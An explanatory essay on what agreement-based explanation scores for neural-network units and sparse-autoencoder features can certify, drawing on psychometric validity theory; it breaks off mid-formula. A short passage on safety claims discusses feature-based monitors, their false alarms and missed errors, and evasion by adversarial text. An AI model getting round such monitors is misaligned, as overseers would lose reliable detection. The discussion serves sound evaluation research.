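# What agreement scores can and cannot certify about interpretability explanations

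## What is an explanation score, and what would make it valid?

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, but nobody decides what the intermediate results should stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out. They often divide the network's inner activity into small pieces, attach a short description to each piece, and grade the description by how well it agrees with what the piece does. That grade is an explanation score. Researchers use it to compare methods, and some treat a high average as evidence that a model's parts are interpretable.

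### Units, features and labels

A *unit* is any single number that a network computes for each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word for both the activation of one neuron and any weighted combination of neurons. Many individual neurons are hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* argues that patterns spread across many neurons make better units, and splits a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 such patterns.

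The tool that finds the patterns is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many. It works in two steps. Given the list of activations x at some point in the model, the first step computes a value for each feature i:

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

A *feature*, which some papers call a latent, is one unit of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder approximates a model's activations, x, in two steps. It first computes each feature's value as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. It then multiplies each feature's value by a fixed direction and adds up the results. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises feature activity, and the penalty keeps most features at zero on any given input.

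Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or a piece of one). Feature 31164353 responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge, but it also activates more weakly on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. Researchers therefore have to pick a threshold, and the unit *fires* on an input when its activation is above that threshold.

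"Golden Gate Bridge" is the feature's *label*, a short text meant to explain what makes the feature fire. The autoencoder doesn't label features, so someone has to read the texts that activate each one most and describe them in a phrase. Another language model usually does this, because there are too many features to label by hand. The website Neuronpedia alone offers a search over 50 million features and similar units. The labels vary in quality. On Neuronpedia, one feature of the open model Llama 3.1 has the label "words related to detection, monitoring, or assessing various conditions and materials", which GPT-4o-mini wrote. A reader can't tell at a glance whether that label is right or far too broad, which is why people want a score.

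### Two lists over the same inputs

Published evaluations look very different. In some, paid raters look at the pictures that activate a neuron most and decide whether the label fits. In others, a language model reads the label and predicts the activations. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 existing methods and showed that they all have the same form. Each method uses a fixed set of inputs and two lists, one recording how strongly the unit responds to each input and the other recording how far the label applies to it. The score depends only on those two lists.

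Their illustration uses six animal pictures and a unit that fires only on pets:

| | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label "pet" applies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label "dog" applies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label "animal" applies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Pet" matches the unit exactly. "Dog" leaves out the cat, and "animal" includes three pictures on which the unit does not fire. Scoring methods differ in how they count these two errors, and some ignore one of them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses set theory to reach a similar view. It defines a concept as a set of data points and interpretation as aligning a human's set with the model's.

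Both lists depend on which inputs and threshold the researcher chooses, and on whether they work with whole texts or single tokens. A person or a model also has to judge where the label applies, and a language model may judge "planning verbs" differently from a linguist.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses the current form of this procedure to evaluate a language model built so that only a few neurons are active at once. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini first described the contexts that activated the neuron most. Then, using only that description, it classified 20 new texts as activating the neuron or not; ten of them did. Its average accuracy was 0.866, which the paper presents as quantitative evidence that the neurons are more interpretable than those of a comparable ordinary model. The score itself shows only that one language model, using these descriptions, classified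 about 87% of these texts correctly. Concluding from this that the neurons are interpretable requires a further argument.

### Four claims that a high score might support

Suppose the label "Golden Gate Bridge" gets a high score. The most modest conclusion is the *descriptive claim*, that the label matches the unit's activity on the inputs tested. The two lists are direct evidence for this claim, so the score nearly establishes it, provided the score counts both kinds of error and the second list correctly records where the bridge comes up.

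The *generalisation claim* is that the label would also match on inputs nobody tested. Support for this claim depends on how the tested inputs were chosen, and in particular whether they included hard cases, such as other suspension bridges or passages about San Francisco that never mention this one. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate a label as weakly supported if it rests on selected activating examples alone. They count correct predictions on unseen examples, both firing and non-firing, as moderate support. For anything stronger, they want near-misses and counterexamples, along with a check that the label separates the feature from its close neighbours. The evidence can also be stronger for one direction of error than the other. Templeton and colleagues could show that when the bridge feature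 was strongly active, the text was about the bridge, but they had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature activates when a text is about the bridge.

A *causal claim* says that the unit affects the model's output in the way the label suggests. Neither list contains any outputs, so testing this claim requires changing the unit and observing what the model does, however many texts have been scored. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) similarly argues that recovering a plausible decomposition with a sparse autoencoder does not show that the model uses it. Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, who edited a model along a direction with two components. One component tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could change the output but was normally inactive.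 The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, changing the model's answer through a route the model did not use without the edit.

Some researchers use separate terms to mark the distinction. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a "candidate" if it only correlates with a physical property, "validated" if it also passes tests on new data and against matched controls, and "causal" only if interventions show that a later part of the model relies on it.

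The last claim is the *safety claim*, that a decision about deploying, monitoring or trusting a model may rest on the label. Such a decision requires knowing how often the label will be wrong in real use and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, describes a simple scheme in which operators shut a model down if its "code error" feature fires too often. The feature also fires on plenty of text that contains no code error, so the scheme would produce false alarms. Raising the threshold would let some real errors through. The post also raises the concern that the autoencoder may never have found a feature for the thing that matters. No score can address this concern. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for deception and lying, caution that there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying,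 and actually lying".

The ladder has exceptions. A monitor that only reads a feature might work without any causal claim, as long as the generalisation claim holds for the texts it will be used on, including texts from people trying to evade it. Establishing that still takes much more than a score on a sample of ordinary text.

### What psychologists mean by validity

Psychologists have spent most of a century studying how to get from a number to a claim about something nobody can see. A bathroom scale that reports body fat illustrates their basic terms. It sends a weak current through the feet and converts the resistance into a percentage. Body fat is the *construct*, the property that a score is meant to measure but that cannot be observed directly.

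A body-fat scale has good *reliability* if you step off and on again and get the same figure, even if that figure is always five points out. If its readings agree with those of skinfold calipers, which work on a different principle, that is evidence of *convergent validity*. *Discriminant validity* requires that measures of different constructs not agree more than they should. A scale whose body-fat readings rose and fell in step with weight would fail this test, and would overstate the body fat of a muscular athlete. *Criterion validity* means that the score predicts an outcome that matters and is measured separately, such as who later develops diabetes.

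For explanation scores, the construct is roughly how well a label explains a unit. A valid score should stay about the same with fresh texts and another grader, and it should agree with scores computed in a different way. It should not actually be measuring something else, such as how rarely the unit fires. Labels with high scores should also predict what happens when somebody intervenes on the unit.

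The idea of construct validity came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence to rule out other interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition. They argue that a construct gets its meaning from a web of lawlike relations to other constructs and to observations, which they call a nomological network.

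The thermometer shows how a measure can outgrow its first justification. People first had reason to trust a column of mercury because it agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more consistent than touch, giving nearly the same melting point for different samples of a material, and a theory of heat later explained why. Explanation scores are still at the first stage. *Sparse Transformer* justifies its choice of score by its agreement with human assessments of interpretability, and the field has not yet found regularities like those melting points that would give further reason to trust such scores.

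Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added the requirement that a measure should not agree closely with measures of other traits. They treated reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Both are agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Their standard example of failure is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, whose validity R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Its subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, generally less than with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, which left little sign of a separate social ability. Campbell and Fiske also warned that two measures may agree because they share a method. This applies to explanation scores,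 many of which use a language model as the judge.

By the 1980s psychologists had defined several kinds of validity, and Samuel Messick argued in a 1989 handbook chapter that they were all evidence for a single kind. He restated this position in 1995 in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, writing that validity is a property of the meaning people give to a score and the action they base on it, not of the test itself. He named two general threats to validity. An assessment can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as happens when a study scores a label only on the inputs that activate a unit most. It can also pick up something irrelevant, as when a grader sorts the texts correctly using clues unrelated to the label.

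This view is now official. The joint standards of the main American testing bodies, quoted in Shepard (2016), define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". So we can't judge whether an explanation score is valid until someone names the claim it is meant to support. The 0.866 above may be excellent evidence for a descriptive claim but almost no evidence for a safety claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies the same rule to psychological research on language models, where more ambitious claims need more evidence.

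Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, contrasts this broad notion of validity with Denny Borsboom's stricter account, in which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Freiesleben finds this account hard to apply to a language model's "reasoning", since it is unclear what having such an attribute would mean. The account is easier to apply to labels, because a researcher can make a label worse on purpose and see whether its score drops. Oikarinen and colleagues did this, in one check by randomly deleting half of the places where a correct label applied, and many commonly used scores did not drop.

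### Where a network differs from a person

That experiment has no real equivalent in personality testing, and it points to a general advantage of studying networks. Cronbach and Meehl knew that retesting people after a deliberate intervention was more informative than retesting them without one. Their most drastic example was Porteus's finding that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests, from which he argued that the maze was the better measure of planfulness. Nobody could reverse the operation or test the same patient with and without it at the same time, but a researcher can copy a network, set one feature to zero in the copy, and feed both versions the same text. The edit can also leave the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the formula h′ = h + D(z′ − z), where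 h is the model's original activation, z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit, and D holds the features' directions. The edit therefore adds only the change in feature values, mapped through D, to the original activation.

Freiesleben notes that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running more tests on the same language model is easy. Messick thought that directly probing the processes behind people's answers gave possibly the most illuminating evidence, and such probes are routine for neural networks. Psychologists often relied on correlations because they could get nothing better, but interpretability researchers have less excuse for supporting a causal claim with agreement scores alone.

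In other respects, the concepts borrowed from testing people fit explanation scores less well. People exist before anyone tests them, but training an autoencoder creates its features, and an autoencoder of a different size may divide the same activity differently. An explanation score also applies to a unit together with a label, so the same unit can score well with one label and badly with another. Reliability changes its meaning too. A person who retakes a test may be tired or remember the questions. A network that processes the same text twice gives the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences, so when a repeated score changes, the cause is the sample of texts, the model that wrote the label, or the grader.

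## How are the scores computed, and which errors do they catch?

Explanation scores differ in who or what judges where the label applies, and in the formula that compares those judgements with the activations. Several popular formulas give high scores to labels that are much too broad.

### Counting two kinds of error

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, because it also covers every bus stop. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, because it leaves out "won't stop". When both lists contain only yes or no, every token belongs to one of four groups:

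| | Label applies | Label does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Unit does not fire | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Broad labels produce false positives and narrow labels produce false negatives. The common scores combine the four counts in different ways:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

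IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

False positives do not appear in the formula for recall, so a label loses no recall by being too broad. Precision leaves out false negatives instead, so it does not catch labels that are too narrow. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low whenever either is low.

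Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, and its label covers 1,800 tokens, including 900 of those 1,000. The label then has 900 true positives, 900 false positives, 100 false negatives and 998,100 true negatives. The table gives the scores for this label and four other labels of the same feature.

| Tokens the label covers | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Correlation | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
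|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 firing, 900 others | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.950 | 0.999 |
| All 1,000 firing, no others | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 500 firing, no others | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.750 | 0.9995 |
| All 1,000 firing, 1,000 others | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| None | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.500 | 0.999 |

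The first label has an accuracy of 0.999, even though half of what it covers is wrong. A label that applies to nothing has exactly the same accuracy, because the feature is so rare that almost every case is a true negative.

F1 and IoU always put labels in the same order. Write E for the total number of errors, FP + FN. Then

F1 / (2 − F1) = 2TP / (2(2TP + E) − 2TP) = TP / (TP + E) = IoU

IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), which rises with F1, so a label with a higher F1 also has a higher IoU. The first label in the table has an F1 of 0.643, so its IoU is 0.643 / 1.357 = 0.474. Averages over many labels, however, can rank two methods differently depending on the score. If one method produces two labels with F1 scores of 0.6 each, and another produces labels with scores of 1.0 and 0.15, the first has the higher average F1 (0.60 against 0.58) but the lower average IoU (0.43 against 0.54). A paper that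 compares methods by their averages should therefore specify which score it used.

IoU gives 0.50 both to the label that misses half of the firing tokens and to the label that covers twice as many tokens as it should. Telling these errors apart requires recall and precision as well. Papers disagree about which list counts as the truth, so these names can mislead. If the label is the truth and the unit is the detector, recall and precision swap. Oikarinen and colleagues found that one early study used "precision" for what they call recall.

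All these formulas need yes-or-no lists. Pearson correlation also works when the lists contain strengths. With a_i for the real activation on input i, c_i for the strength the label predicts, and ā and c̄ for their averages, it is

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / √[Σ(a_i − ā)² × Σ(c_i − c̄)²]

It equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, whatever scale they use.

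### Network Dissection: people label the pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied IoU to networks that classify images. For each image, a unit in such a network produces a coarse grid of activations, one for each region. The researchers compared these grids with the labels in Broden, which they assembled from five existing image datasets. Human annotators had outlined objects, parts and materials down to the pixel and labelled textures and scenes for whole images. A program supplied the colour names.

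The method has five steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all grid locations in the dataset.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the picture, filling in the values between grid points by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest points.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, add up the pixels where mark and concept overlap across the whole dataset, and divide by the pixels where at least one is present. Leave out pictures that have no labels of the concept's category.
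5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and call it a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

A cutoff of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08, so if the unit and the concept cover equal areas, only about 8% of the unit's pixels lie on the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units pass even this low cutoff in ResNet, the network with the best results.

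The 0.04 cutoff is still well above chance. A unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels regardless of the concept has an expected IoU of at most about 0.005. The fixed firing rate also limits the IoU for large concepts. If a concept fills more than an eighth of the pixels, a unit that fires only on that concept cannot reach 0.04, because it covers too little of the concept. The firing threshold can therefore make an IoU low even when the label is right. These figures are approximate because step 4 drops some pictures. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff changed the number of detectors but left the order of the networks much the same. This supports using the method to compare networks more than it supports any one unit's label.

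Paid raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 pictures with the unit's most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden had few words for the simple patterns found there. This check measures something close to recall. The raters never saw pictures in which the concept was present but the unit was inactive, so they could not catch a label that was too broad.

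Another experiment gives better evidence that the method measures something about the network. Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's 256 units with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that a later layer could undo exactly. The network could classify pictures as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the high scores had come only from the pictures and the annotations, they should have stayed high after the rotation.

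### Longer labels and the need for fresh data

Network Dissection can choose only from the concepts in its dataset. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, widened the choice by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT, producing labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their program finds these formulas with a beam search. It scores each concept on its own by IoU and keeps the best ten. It then joins each of the ten to every concept in every permitted way, scores the results, keeps the best ten again, and repeats this up to a maximum length.

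The average IoU for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, Network Dissection, which gives each unit the single concept that matches it best, labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and one of ten, which includes pitches, courts and baseball grounds but excludes football fields and railings, raises it to 0.17. The unit apparently responds to most kinds of sports ground.

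However, some of the rise in IoU would occur even if the longer formulas described the unit no better. A full search over longer formulas includes the shorter ones, so its best score on the same pictures cannot go down. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them, each step of the beam search tries about 33,000 formulas, or roughly 300,000 by length ten, and some will fit by chance. Adding "AND NOT railing" raises the IoU if the unit happened to be inactive in the few pictures that contain both a sports ground and a railing, whether or not railings affect the unit.

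Mu and Andreas searched for formulas and scored them on the same data, so their gain reflects both better descriptions and chance fits. They report that the increase is statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), but an increase guaranteed by the search could also be significant. Finding the formula on one set of pictures and computing its IoU on another would address this. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to find and score every kind of explanation, and this matters more as the number of candidate labels grows.

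A better search algorithm does not remove the problem. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate that checking every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Their method finds the formula with the highest IoU on the data searched without checking them all. They used it to show that 10–40% of the beam search's labels were not the best by this measure when concepts overlapped. But a more thorough search is also better at finding formulas that fit that data by accident.

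Some of the formulas helped predict what happens on new inputs. One unit that contributed to the class "swimming hole" had a label meaning "water that is not blue". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". Mu and Andreas chose these examples, though, and they warn against treating the units' labels as causal proof.

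A high IoU doesn't make a formula informative either. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its units got an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. They describe this unit as "unclear", although it scores far higher than the three clearer units shown beside it. Nearly every sentence contains a noun, so the formula probably covers most of the dataset.

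### Simulation: a language model predicts the activations

No dataset marks every property that a passage of text might have, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a language model both to write the labels and to judge where they apply. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of notes for a university class, describes the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and picked the 20 that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a label from these texts. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

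The second list contains the simulator's predictions, so a low score can mean that the label is bad or that the simulator applied it incorrectly. Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied a small version of the procedure to features. GPT-4 wrote each label from five of the 20 most activating fragments. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature's activations on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in total. If all 640 tokens had come from random text, probably only the most common features would have activated strongly, and a correlation is undefined if the real activations never vary.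 Random text alone would, however, have been a fairer sample of the model's usual input.

Researchers call this mixture *top-and-random* sampling, and it makes broad labels look better than they are. For the feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for example, the five strongest fragments all contain one of those phrases, and the random fragments may not contain "stop" at all. The label "the word stop" then produces perfect predictions on these fragments, although it would wrongly predict that the feature responds to "bus stop". EleutherAI makes the same criticism, describing simulation scoring as biased towards recall.

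OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI adds that even high-scoring labels might do badly on unusual text, because they only describe a correlation.

Scores rose when Bills and colleagues changed the units to suit the labels. Neurons in one layer had an average top-and-random score of 0.147. The researchers then started from random directions in that layer, wrote a label for each, and repeatedly adjusted the direction so that its activity agreed better with the simulator's predictions. The average score for these directions reached 0.718. As with the search for formulas, a score used to choose the unit needs to be checked on fresh text.

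More recent work uses the same name for a different task. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) asks the simulator for one number from 0 to 10 for each whole text. A label that names the right topic but the wrong word could score well on this version and badly on the original, which needs a prediction for every token.

### Detection and fuzzing: a language model answers yes or no

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a label for a sparse feature should mainly predict whether the feature fires at all. They therefore treat the label as a classifier that should separate texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it doesn't. This is also much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 test texts per feature, they put the cost of scoring 100,000 features at $588 for detection,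 $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

In *detection*, the judge receives a label and five short texts in shuffled order, and marks each text 1 if the label fits it or 0 if it doesn't. In one of the main experiments, each feature had 100 texts on which it fired and 100 on which it didn't. The texts on which it fired included ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

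That spread exposes labels that describe only the strongest activations. For one feature, Llama saw only the top examples and wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which had a detection accuracy of 0.74. Its label from a wider sample also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. But a wider sample can also make the pattern harder to find. For another feature, the wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, while the label from the top examples, about food and leftovers, scored 0.89.

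*Fuzzing* also shows the judge a label and several texts, but some words in each text are marked. The judge decides whether the label describes the marked words. In some texts the marks are on the words that make the feature fire, and in others they are on the wrong words.

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. One feature, labeled as responding to "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge could tell that a marked "is" fitted the label, but many texts contain such a verb, so the label did little to help the judge pick out the texts on which the feature fired. A label that names the right subject but the wrong words should score high on detection and low on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

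Fuzzing is also easier than simulation. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the judge only had to tell marked links from other marked text, whereas the simulator had to work out which part of the address made the feature fire. The difficulty of either test depends heavily on the wrong answers the researcher supplies.

The scores also depend on how strictly the judge reads the label. The prompts for detection and fuzzing both include worked answers for a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The detection example rejects a text about a defensive end, but the fuzzing example accepts marks on "running backs" and on the "end" of "defensive end". A judge that follows these examples would read the label strictly in detection and loosely in fuzzing.

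Later studies turn the answers into a score in different ways. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark SAEBench and describes its score as "average precision", but the formula it gives is accuracy, the share of the judge's answers that are correct. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports the AUC for both tests, which is the chance that a random firing text gets a higher rating than a random non-firing one, with ties counting half. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports balanced accuracy on 20 firing and 20 non-firing texts. Ten of the non-firing texts are harder to reject than random text because the feature was active in them but stayed below the threshold.

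If the judge answers only yes or no, the AUC equals balanced accuracy, which is ½ × (recall + the share of non-firing texts correctly rejected). If there are also equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts, both equal accuracy. The choice of texts matters whichever measure is used. The result of a test with equal groups is weak evidence about precision on ordinary text, where non-firing texts are far more common.

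### Spoiling a good label on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which formulas distinguish a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad. In their example, a neuron fires only on pets, and the label "pet" scores 1 on recall, precision and IoU. The broader label "animal" also scores 1 on recall, but 0.5 on precision and IoU. The narrower label "dog" scores 1 on precision, but 0.67 on recall and IoU. IoU is the only one of the three that scores "pet" higher than both other labels.

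They turned this example into two tests. Both start from a correct label and a record of every input to which it applies.

- The *missing labels test* randomly deletes about half of those inputs from the record, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The *extra labels test* adds random other inputs until the record is about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A formula should give the spoiled record a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted any drop of more than 0.001. To pass, a formula had to show such a drop for more than 90% of units in both tests. They ran the tests on real units from image and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly and fired at various rates.

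Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all possible thresholds for the label's predictions. The table gives the results on real units for 12 of the 18 measures, and its last column gives the results of a further test.

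| Measure | Units whose score dropped, missing labels | Units whose score dropped, extra labels | Known-function test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.798 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.765 |
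| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.722 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.085 |

Recall never dropped when the label became too broad, as its formula implies. Most of the other failures occurred with rare units. In the million-token example, doubling the number of tokens a perfect label covers lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005, which is too little to count as a drop, while IoU falls by half.

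Correlation passed easily on a uniform sample of inputs but failed on a top-and-random sample, so the failure came from the sampling rather than the formula. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of strengths, did badly on both kinds of sample. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, Anthropic used Spearman correlation with top-and-random sampling in both *Towards monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

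The extra labels test could add anything, but real mistakes may not be random. Someone who labels a dog neuron "animal", for example, wrongly includes cats and horses, which resemble dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with real broader categories and got almost the same results.

Weak measures are so common partly because they take less work to compute. Recall, for example, only requires raters to judge inputs on which the unit fires. The measures that passed also require judgements on other inputs, most of which have nothing to do with the label. Researchers can still oversample inputs where the unit is active, provided that the formula corrects for the uneven sampling. They can also measure recall on existing inputs and precision on newly generated ones, then combine the two into F1.

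### Units whose function is already known

The last column of the table comes from a different kind of test, which uses units whose meaning is already known. For example, a unit in the last layer of an image classifier stands for the class whose probability it sets. Oikarinen and colleagues took such units in ten settings, used each measure to score every pairing of a unit with a candidate label, and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. A measure gets 1 if every correct pairing scores higher than every incorrect one, and close to 0 if it ranks the pairings at random.

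Correlation scored highest, at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity and AUPRC. F1 and IoU both scored 0.814 because they rank labels identically, and recall scored 0.672. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that correlation beats IoU because it uses the strength of each activation. IoU needs a threshold, and no single threshold suits every unit.

The measures' scores differ less on this test than they did with the spoiled labels. Precision fails the missing labels test badly, yet it scored 0.804 here, just behind F1. Perhaps most of the incorrect candidates were about something else, so a measure could reject them without judging well how broad a label should be. The units may also be unrepresentative, because training gives a final-layer unit its meaning directly, while a feature in the middle of a language model may have no exact description. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying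 too strongly on these results for that reason.

They also say that passing the missing and extra labels tests is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes both and ranks second on units of known function, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Adding the same constant to every activation changes the cosine score, even though the label describes the pattern as well as before. Both tests also used correct records of where each concept was present. In simulation, detection and fuzzing, a language model supplies that record, so if the model misreads the label, the score can be wrong even when the formula is sound.

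## How does the rarity of a feature change what a score means?

Accuracy, AUC and balanced accuracy failed the tests with spoiled labels mainly on units that rarely fire. Meehl and Rosen (1955) described the same problem in clinical psychology. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, they argued that a diagnostic test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The *base rate* is how often something occurs in the population being scored. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have a disorder. A psychologist who diagnoses nobody is right 95% of the time. If a sign appears in 80% of patients with the disorder and 20% of the others, a psychologist who relies on it is right only 80% of the time, and just 17% of the patients who show it have the disorder. Meehl and Rosen complained that nobody could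 judge the efficiency of most published tests, partly because base rates were "virtually never reported".

*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they also noticed colleagues tended to confuse the 80% with the 17%. For labels, the 80% corresponds to recall and the 17% to precision. The problem persists in medicine too. *MMSE in primary care practice* discusses a short dementia screening test. A positive result is less likely to be correct in a family doctor's surgery than in a specialist clinic, because a smaller proportion of the people tested at the surgery are impaired.

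Most features are much rarer than most disorders. In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features were active on any one token. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, the average feature therefore fires on fewer than one token in 2,000. In one autoencoder of that size, about 30% of the features in each layer fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. On text closer to its training data, only 15% fired fewer than 200 times and 1% never fired, so a feature's base rate also depends on the text.

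### Fifty firing tokens and fifty others

The label in the million-token example covers 900 of the 1,000 tokens on which its feature fires and 900 of the 999,000 others. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-firing tokens that it covers, is 0.09%. Suppose a researcher tests the label on 50 firing and 50 non-firing tokens. On average, it covers 45 of the firing tokens and 0.045 of the others. Balanced accuracy is then about 0.95, and precision is about 0.999 in the sample but 0.50 in the full million tokens.

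The gap comes entirely from the mix of tokens. For a base rate p,

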